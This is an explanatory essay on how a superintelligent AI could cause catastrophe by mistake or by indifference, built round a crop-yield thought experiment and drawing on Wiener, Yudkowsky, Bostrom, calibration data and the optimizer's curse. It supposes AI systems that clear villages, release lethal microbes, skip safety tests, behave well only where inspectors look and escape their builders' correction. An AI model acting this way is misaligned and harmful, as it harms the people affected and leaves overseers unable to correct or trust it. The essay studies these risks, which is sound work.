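# How a superintelligent AI could cause catastrophe by mistake or by indifference to people

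## What counts as a catastrophic error by a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system more capable than humans in virtually every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that this breadth matters. A chess program that can beat every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

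For more than sixty years, researchers have argued that a very capable machine could do enormous damage without anybody wanting the damage. It could make a mistake, as scientists and engineers do, with much more powerful tools in hand. Or it could do its job well when the job, as the system has it, leaves people out. (Deliberate misuse, where a person turns an AI system into a weapon, is a separate subject.)

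A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets an approximate threshold of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that the worst outcomes should be kept distinct. Billions could die while the species survives, and people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any say over where civilisation goes. Showing that AI could cause a famine therefore doesn't establish that it could cause extinction. Human populations live far apart and differ in how much they rely on infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive.

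### Objectives, proxies and indifference

An objective is the outcome that a system's choices steer towards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained the idea with a car ride in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is confident that the ride will end at the airport. People dealing with a superintelligence would likewise be unable to foresee its methods, so a great deal would depend on whether it had the right objective.

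None of this requires consciousness or feelings. People use the word "objective" for several things, however, so it matters which one is meant. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the score that developers use in training, the instruction that a user gives, and the objective that best describes what the system does once it is in use. These can differ, as when developers reward a system for one thing and it ends up pursuing another.

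Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable goal that approximates it. For example, tonnes of grain per hectare is a proxy for a well-fed population, and in most years it is a good one.

Indifference means giving human welfare no weight, for or against. In Yudkowsky's often-quoted description, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but it can use your atoms for something else. A spreadsheet is also indifferent in this sense, but this doesn't worry people because a spreadsheet can't do much.

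### One task, three disasters

Suppose that people ask a superintelligence to raise crop yields, and that the objective it ends up with is tonnes harvested and nothing else.

A superintelligent AI whose only goal is to increase crop tonnage could design a soil microbe that it predicts will feed nitrogen to wheat and rice, and release it worldwide. If the prediction is wrong, the microbe might crowd out fungi that the roots depend on, causing harvests to collapse and famine to follow. This would be a capability error, an action whose result the system itself would count as a failure and which happened because the system predicted, reasoned or executed wrongly.

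In another version, the microbe works and harvests double, but it also gives off spores that kill people who breathe them in. The system's objective doesn't include avoiding such deaths. The system may never have checked for this danger, or it may have found it and released the microbe anyway. In both cases, the release succeeded by the system's own standard. This is unshared harm, meaning damage to people that is no loss to the system.

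In the remaining version, there is no microbe and everything goes as planned. The system works out that much of the world's best soil lies under towns and villages, clears them, and plants wheat. It carries out its plan competently but has an objective error, meaning a fault in what it aims at, so performing better makes the outcome worse for people.

The lethal microbe and the cleared villages both come from an objective that omits people, but they need separate names because they differ in how much grain the system would have to give up to spare the victims. The spores add nothing to the harvest, and if a harmless strain yields equally well, a system that gave human life even a tiny weight would choose it. Sparing the villagers means giving up grain, because the plan needs their land, and a tiny weight might not be enough to save them.

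A system that values only tonnes of harvest would test for a microbe that ruins crops but not for one that kills people. Suppose a field trial delays harvests, losing *c* tonnes, but would reliably expose a bad strain before release. If the strain has a probability *p* of ruining crops, with a loss of *L* tonnes, the trial is worth running whenever *pL* is greater than *c*. With a 1 per cent chance of losing two billion tonnes, the system should accept a delay that loses up to 20 million tonnes. Now let *q* be the probability that the strain kills people. The loss in tonnes is zero, so the system values a trial for human safety at *q* × 0 = 0 and skips it, however short the delay and however likely the deaths.

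That zero is an idealisation, because a system that still relies on farmers and power-station crews loses something when they die, and so does one that people would switch off after the first deaths. But these systems have this reason for caution only while they need those people or can still be switched off by them.

The three disasters call for different arguments. Anyone who predicts a catastrophic capability error has to explain why a system would make a mistake that it has every reason to avoid and is better than any human at avoiding. At first sight, greater intelligence seems to make such an error less likely. Anyone who predicts unshared harm or the clearing of the villages doesn't need to question the system's competence. They have to show that a system could come to have an objective that leaves people out, and that nobody would notice or intervene in time. The remedies differ too.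 Better prediction would have prevented the famine but would not have helped the villagers, who would have been saved if the system had cared about people. Even a thoroughly benevolent system could still release the wrong microbe.

### Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Most of the classic warnings concern objectives. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an influential early one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described checkers programs that learned from experience and, after 10 to 20 hours of working and training, could outplay the person who had programmed them. This was his reply to people who dismissed the danger on the ground that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in.

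In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he cannot sell all the bottles it makes. In another, a learning machine controls the button in a nuclear war. It trains on a war game, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Wiener wrote that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may well win on points at the cost of national survival. Both machines work properly, but the objective they achieve is only a proxy for what people want.

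Wiener also worried that a machine might act too fast for people to notice a problem in time to stop it. He compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no signal about where their limbs are, so they fall over. The factory owner could have halted production on any day of the six months before he found out. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, Wiener concluded, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The crop microbe fits this warning better than the factory does, because nobody can recall the microbe once it is released.

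Yudkowsky was more concerned with what the builders believe. In a draft of his chapter, he wrote that few people would knowingly push a button that causes a global catastrophe, and that the alarming case is someone who confidently believes the button does something else (Yudkowsky, 2006). The published chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic describes two ways for builders to go wrong. One is philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing, so that even success helps nobody. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who has an AI install communism, libertarianism, or whatever system the programmer favours. The programmer has given the AI a means instead of an end, and no way to reconsider when the policy turns out to make people miserable.

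In a technical failure, the code does not do what its builders think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army that he warned may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks and fifty of empty forest. It then sorted another hundred photographs without an error, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny days.

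He used the story to criticise a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and then to treat that happiness as their motive. If such a machine counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as happiness, a powerful enough one might fill the galaxy with them. The danger is that a weak system can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test, and the easier method becomes available after its builders have lost the power to correct it. In the same way, a system that pursues only tonnage would look safe on a trial farm with no village on it.

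In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm, the kind of neural network in the tank story. This criticism of the analogy seems right, since a system that learns from reward need not rely on a crude image classifier. But it leaves open what the reward should measure, and who would correct the measure once the system no longer had to accept corrections.

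In both of Yudkowsky's categories of failure, the builders make the mistake. His term "technical failure" is easy to confuse with a capability error, but the machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces has made no mistake by the standard of its own goal.

Bostrom's 2014 book lists such cases as "malignant failure modes", meaning failures that end in existential catastrophe. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, notes that these failures leave no chance to try again and can happen only if the project first succeeds to an unprecedented degree. Most botched projects yield a system that does very little. The guide compares this to a satellite navigation unit, which probably won't work if its wires are in the wrong places but will guide you fairly well to a wrong address. A wrong objective is like the wrong address, and a capability error is like bad wiring,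 although a system with one such fault can still be powerful.

Two of Bostrom's failure modes apply to the crop example. One is perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. For example, a system told to make people smile might manipulate their facial muscles and ignore their happiness. Bostrom agrees that such a clever system would know what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles, and knowing their intent would give it no reason to change that goal. A builder could try to make "do what we meant" the goal, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that this is a major technical challenge in its own right and that no program does it automatically.

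The other is infrastructure profusion: in the service of some goal, the system turns everything within reach into equipment. Clearing villages for wheat is a modest instance. Bostrom argued that even a limited goal might not protect people. A system told to make exactly ten paperclips can always become slightly more certain that there really are ten, by building more instruments to count them, and on its own terms that beats stopping. (His third mode, "mind crime", concerns cruelty to simulated minds inside the machine and raises different questions.)

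The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the same guide, thinks such scenarios project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so intelligence alone would give a machine no reason to dominate anyone. This is a good objection to stories of robot conquest, but a much weaker one to Bostrom's cases, because a system can flatten a village with no wish to rule the villagers. If intelligence and goals are separate, as Pinker holds, then a brilliant system can have a goal as narrow as tonnage. His scepticism is more persuasive about whether anyone would build a system with such an open-ended goal. The guide lists kinds of goal that should make endless expansion less attractive, including goals with short time horizons and goals that need few resources to fulfil.

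### Where the fault gets in

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) call a catastrophe accidental if the developers and users did not intend it, a definition that covers all three crop disasters. They sort accidents by whether the fault arose in specification, learning, execution or some mixture of these.

A specification is at fault when at least one of the plans that score best under it is a plan people would reject. "Maximise tonnes" fails that test as soon as clearing villages is among the options. A mismatch between the score and what people want is not enough by itself. Someone who measures the harvest in kilograms changes every score and no decision. (Exactly when a proxy objective leads to harm is a question with a mathematical literature of its own.)

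Learning can go wrong even if the specification is sound. Developers might add a heavy penalty for harming people, and training might still produce a system that avoids harm only where inspectors are looking. In an execution fault, the system pursues the right goal but fails to achieve it. For example, a microbe that thrived in greenhouse soil may behave quite differently in a monsoon. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system can be pursuing the intended task even when its learned behaviour fails to carry over to new conditions.

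Capability errors come from faults in execution. Objective errors can come from faults in either specification or learning. The villagers could not tell which of the two was responsible, but the developers would need to know, because rewriting the instruction won't fix a system that never learned to follow it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against blaming the objective for every failure.

Chin uses a simpler split, between systems that succeed at something we do not want and systems that fail at something we want. The cleared villages are an example of the first kind, and the famine is an example of the second. The lethal microbe fits neither well, because the system succeeded at giving people the bigger harvests they wanted.

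A fault of any of these kinds is not enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who argues that a catastrophe would follow to identify the mechanism, explain how the system's deployment lets the effects grow so large, and show why the safeguards would not contain them. A crop system might have all three faults and never hurt anyone if it can only recommend strains to a competent regulator, who tests each one on plants and animals before anybody sows it.

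## Why would greater intelligence not put an end to serious mistakes?

A superintelligence would be better than any person at avoiding mistakes caused by a lack of ability, but it could still make serious ones because it would also attempt harder things. A heart surgeon is better than a first-aider at nearly everything a first-aider does, yet loses more patients because surgeons attempt harder procedures, such as replacing a heart valve.

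### Harder tasks and the incompetence gap

The essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (January 2025), by a writer who goes by juggins, argues from four premises that greater intelligence would not put an end to serious mistakes. The first is that a system gets good at something by trying it and seeing what happens, so a crop system that had read everything ever written about soil would still learn something from its first field. There are exceptions, such as chess programs, which became far better than people by playing against themselves. That worked because a chess program has the complete rules, which makes its practice games as good as real ones, whereas nobody has complete rules for how a continent's soil behaves.

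The second premise is that any system that acts will sometimes fail. A system that tried only what it was sure it could do would learn very little. Most of these failures are minor, such as a tray of dead seedlings.

Third, there is always a harder task. AI testing is an example. Once language models passed 90 per cent on popular exams, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) introduced a much harder one, called *Humanity's Last Exam*, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. People would probably treat a crop system in the same way, and give it a country to manage after it had done well with a farm. The harder task would be tempting, but the system or its owners could decline it.

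The last premise is that generalisation has limits, so success on easier tasks doesn't guarantee success on the next one. Suppose a microbe does well on a thousand scattered trial farms, where useful fungi can spread back from the untreated land around each farm. Once every farm uses the microbe, no untreated land is left for the fungi to spread from, and a harm that no trial could reveal appears everywhere at once.

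If the premises hold, a system will keep making mistakes at the limit of its ability, however capable it becomes. Those mistakes would be catastrophic only if the system also attempted something in which an error would kill people on a huge scale and nobody could undo it.

Whether a more intelligent system still makes serious mistakes depends on its incompetence gap, the distance between the tasks it will attempt and those it can do reliably. A pocket calculator has almost no gap because it attempts only arithmetic. Greater ability narrows the gap only if the difficulty of the tasks the system attempts grows more slowly than its skill.

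To avoid attempting tasks it cannot do reliably, a system needs good calibration, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration comes from comparing confidence with results, so it is hardest at the edge of a system's ability, where there are few results. If a system has done something ten times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, since a system that fails that often has about a 5 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. To show by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, it would need about 3,000 successes and no failures. Nobody could run that many trials of an action such as releasing a microbe worldwide.

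Language models have been bad at judging how likely they are to be right on very hard questions. In the *Humanity's Last Exam* results that Scale AI published on 1 May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46 per cent of the questions right and had a calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual success, of 51 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro got 44 per cent right with a calibration error of 38 per cent. Amazon's much weaker Nova Pro got 4 per cent right with an error of 80 per cent. The stronger models were better calibrated partly because a model that is confident about everything becomes better calibrated as it gets more answers right. It loses that advantage when the questions get harder.

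### Rare failures accumulate

Even a very reliable system will probably fail at some point if it acts often enough. If each action has a probability *p* of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is about 63 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about 1 in a million. If a system with that lower rate took a million actions, the chance would again be about 63 per cent.

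The expected number of failures can be a misleading guide to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. It would fail about once on average, but most failures are harmless or reversible. If only one failure in a thousand does irreversible harm, the risk of such harm is about 0.1 per cent, and a sensible system would take extra care over the actions that could cause it. Failures may also not be independent. If there is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden flaw makes every action fail, the expected number of failures is the same, but the chance of having any is only 1 in 10,000.

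Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far a model's accuracy on a single try can differ from its consistency. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then used the results to calculate how often a model would answer correctly on all 16 tries at a group, four for each variant.

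The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when all 16 answers in a group had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

The results also allow a rough check on the assumption of independence. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of getting one question right four times running. If its failures on the four variants were independent, it would get a whole group right 77.4 per cent of the time, and the measured figure was 80.5 per cent. For variants of an easy question, then, independence was a fairly good approximation. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from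 questions that it sometimes got right. (Whether errors become more erratic as systems improve is a separate question.)

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions because earlier models had failed them, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. Individual volunteers, who tried one question from each group, got 90.8 per cent right. Consistency improved with capability, from 18.6 per cent of groups for the weakest model to 92.4 per cent for the strongest. This is evidence that mistakes become rarer as systems improve, but it doesn't show that they become rare enough for a system that acts millions of times.

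The models and the volunteers found different tasks hard, which is stronger evidence against the view that high intelligence brings reliability. The volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they easily counted objects, which was among the models' worst tasks. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, which is the kind of failure to generalise that juggins's last premise predicts. However, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and a system that was better than people in virtually every domain would presumably see better.

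### Choosing among many plans

Comparing many plans to avoid mistakes introduces an error of its own. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making at Duke University, named it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Suppose a crop system estimates the harvest from each of 100 plans and picks the plan with the highest estimate. Its errors average out to zero, so it isn't generally optimistic. But a plan can come top because it is good or because the system has overestimated its harvest, so the chosen plan is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

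*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that a system tends to overestimate the plan it chooses. The system picks the plan with the highest estimated value, so the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, while its true value is no higher. The system therefore overestimates the chosen plan by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Its error about the best plan averages zero, so on average it cannot underestimate its choice, and it will overestimate it if errors ever lead it to pick the wrong plan.

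The overestimate grows with the number of plans. If all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of three plans is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of ten by 1.54, according to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 plans, so if the standard deviation of the system's errors is 10 million tonnes, the plan it chooses will on average yield about 25 million tonnes less than it expects.

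The curse is worst when the plans are equally good, because errors in the estimates alone then decide which one is chosen. When one plan is much better than the rest, it usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their earlier simulation of three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The winner is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first reported, so the curse fades more slowly than they had thought as the plans become more different.

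A more intelligent system would make smaller errors, but it would probably also search through more plans. Among a million equally good plans, the one that looks best is overrated by about 4.9 standard deviations of the estimation error, nearly twice the figure for 100. A system that halved its errors and went from 100 plans to a million would therefore overrate its chosen plan by about as much as before.

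The standard remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards what is typical for plans of that kind. Suppose that such plans yield *m* tonnes on average, that their true yields have a standard deviation of *τ* around that average, and that the system's errors have a standard deviation of *σ*. The revised estimate is then

*m* + *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) × (original estimate − *m*).

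If all the plans are equally good, *τ* is zero and every revised estimate is *m*, so the winner is no longer overrated. More generally, the correction removes the bias if the system is right about how much the plans differ and how large its own errors are. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents the remedy as conceptually simple and quotes Smith and Winkler's statement of this condition. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from.

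A system that underestimates its own errors can expect far too much of the plan it chooses. Suppose the true yields of 100 plans have a standard deviation of 10 million tonnes. The system believes the errors in its estimates have the same standard deviation, but the real figure is 20 million. After shrinking its estimates toward the average to allow for error, it will expect the plan with the highest estimate to beat the average plan by about 28 million tonnes, when the real margin will be about 11 million. The system is most likely to be miscalibrated in this way when the plans are of an unfamiliar kind.

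An overrated plan isn't necessarily bad, and if 100 plans really are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the system picks. The danger comes when the system compares its pick with a safer alternative, such as leaving the soil alone. A commenter on the same essay illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be wrong by up to about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

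### Chaos and prediction

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are impossible to predict for long because tiny uncertainties about their starting state grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger worked out a simpler example for the research group AI Impacts, in which a pinball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gap between disks is 5 centimetres.

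If two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart hit the same disk, of radius *R*, its curve makes them strike at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. When they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as they were, which is a factor of 5. If they started the width of an atom apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces they are at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other misses it completely.

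More thinking doesn't help predict the ball's path, because the rules are already known and the geometry is easy. Better measurement helps only a little. Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a thousandth of a millimetre, a 10,000-fold improvement, extends the prediction by about six bounces. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits further gains, because measuring the position more precisely makes the speed less certain.

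Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They point out that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details aren't. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but people know roughly how wet the season will be, and that may be all a system for managing crops needs. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

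A system could avoid some mistakes if it knew how far ahead its predictions were reliable. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no computable reasoner can work this out for every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch, and its conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a system doesn't need a method that works for every environment. Weather forecasters learned when their forecasts stop being useful by comparing them with the weather. A superintelligence could do the same for anything it can observe many times, but not for something it will do only once.

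### A climb to Armageddon

Even if failures become rarer, each one may do more damage. A system that fails a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much harm each time causes ten times the expected harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne extend this reasoning in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* and conclude that, under certain assumptions, making AI safer makes things worse.

One argument against AI safety measures uses the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. The argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious failure will happen at some point, where "failure" means something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it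 first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One, which they call optimism, is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can get. It also requires precision, like hitting a bullseye, whereas great power can do damage almost at random. Even if AI helps with safety, they argue, the balance between safety and danger will still fluctuate, and one bad period may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

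Mitigation means accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. The philosophers reply that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. But they concede that some measures both prevent falls and limit the harm from them. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so they could be worth having even if they lead her to climb higher.

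Cappelen and colleagues use "holism" for replies that look beyond the first failure. One reply is that people might learn from that failure, and another is that AI's benefits might outweigh it. A third is that it could be a mistake to care so much about which disaster comes first. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, saving the village means that the first disaster will be a bigger one, but people should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but answer that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, or that preventing the early ones won't make the later ones happen sooner.

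The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that failure is certain. If the failure rate stays constant, the chance of at least one failure does approach certainty over time, but the rate could fall. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent this year and halves every year after that, the total chance over all future time stays below 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues have to claim that fallible people and equipment keep the rate above some minimum, and then a lot depends on how low that minimum is. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would take almost 700 years for a disaster to become more likely than not. The comparison with chalk also doesn't fit safety measures that would stop the climb altogether by keeping people from building more powerful systems. The argument still supports a more modest point, that a good safety record with weaker systems is not enough if the damage from a single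 failure is growing faster than failures are becoming rare.

### Could a superintelligence work around its limits?

A superintelligence could rehearse its plans in simulation to avoid mistakes, but the simulation could still miss serious problems. The case for this approach is that it might need few measurements, since what the system learned about one molecule would hold for every molecule of the same kind, and it could work upwards from molecules to cells and whole plants. A sufficiently intelligent system would then make almost no mistakes. But it would still have to find out what lives in each field, and in a chaotic system small gaps in that knowledge quickly lead to large prediction errors. The optimizer's curse also applies. If the system tests a million microbes in a simulator and picks the one that scores best, that microbe is more likely than the others to have faults the simulator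 misses. Real trials would expose some of those faults, but the trials could be dangerous too.

The system could also wait, and a patient system with a long future would lose little by testing for another decade. Deadlines and rivals would give it more to lose by waiting. Suppose another year of testing would cut the risk of ruining the world's crops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival system will take over the land during that year and grow something else. If the system counts both outcomes as equally bad, it should release the microbe now, because waiting carries a total risk of about 5.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for releasing it now. The people in charge might also refuse to wait, particularly during a food shortage.

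Avoiding chaotic systems is a better answer. AI Impacts notes that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back to them, so they don't have to predict a long series of bounces. Control can often replace prediction. Engineers can hold a pendulum upright by rapidly vibrating its pivot, without forecasting how it would otherwise swing. Similarly, an AI crop system could design a microbe that dies unless farmers keep feeding it a particular nutrient, so that they could end a bad release by stopping the supply. This would remove much of the danger where such a design exists. But it works by keeping mistakes correctable, so it doesn't help with actions that are irreversible from the start.

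Finally, a superintelligence could learn where it is weak and, for those tasks, use another system or ask for a second opinion. But it would have to notice when it is facing such a task. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to look for signs of doubt in models' wrong answers, and it found them in only 19 per cent. (They didn't check how often models express doubt when they are right.) Second opinions help most when the checkers have different weaknesses. If three checkers each miss 1 per cent of dangerous plans, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous plan in a million gets past all three. If they all miss the same plans, one in a hundred does. On one question about spatial relationships in the *First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three competing companies, failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three variants.

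## Could its scientific experiments cause a catastrophe?

A superintelligence would have to run experiments, because it could not learn everything about the world by thinking or by simulation. Researchers who train AI systems by trial and error call the resulting danger unsafe exploration. A system must try things to find out what they do, and some things are too dangerous to try even once. The worst experiments would be those that start a process which spreads by itself and which nobody can stop. Physicists have several times had to decide whether to go ahead with an experiment that somebody feared was of this kind. (Experiments on AI systems themselves raise separate problems.)

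### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low, but that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists therefore could not rule out ignition when the Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945. Shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

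Teller and two colleagues wrote out the full argument a year after the test. Fusion adds energy to hot air, while the air's electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei, and found that the loss was always greater, though by a smaller margin at higher temperatures. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the rate and found it was lower than they had assumed. The physicists had been right, but they had set off the bomb before anyone had measured the fusion rate, on which its safety depended.

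Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure, Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up. Compton still seems to have meant the threshold seriously. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

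### Colliders and cosmic rays

Similar fears arose about particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people worried that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert every nucleus they touched into the same kind of matter. A third fear was that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space into a different state.

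Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had long been causing similar collisions. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions destroyed the universe, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth alone had already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

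The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes keeps moving and might pass straight through the Earth. Two beams that collide head-on can leave their products almost at rest, where they could do more harm. Ellis and colleagues answered this objection by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived cosmic ray collisions even though they are dense enough to stop a fast black hole with no electric charge.

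Kent mainly objected to how physicists judged their own numbers. For strangelets, the evidence from nature was weaker, and the upper limits on the risk over RHIC's ten-year life ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Another group put the limit at 1 in 50 million. Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A limit of 1 in 50 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 allows for up to 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed that phrase after Kent criticised it.

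These figures are upper limits, as Kent stressed, and the true risk may be zero. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which suggests that a strangelet could be dangerous only if four separate and unlikely things were all true. Kent did not dispute that argument, but objected that nobody had decided beforehand how small the risk needed to be. British rules on nuclear waste limited the chance of killing about five people to one in a million per year. Kent calculated that the same policy, applied consistently, would require the chance of killing six billion people to be below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

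The case for the LHC's safety also kept changing, as the legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. CERN's 2003 report answered that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed, and the next year a pioneer of the theory questioned it. The argument from dense stars came in 2008. Johnson doesn't conclude that the LHC was dangerous. But the verdict stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, and nearly everyone qualified to check them had some connection with CERN. If a superintelligence reviewed its own experiments, or had a copy of itself review them, the review wouldn't be independent either.

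### When the safety argument is wrong

Any safety report can give the risk only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

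The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

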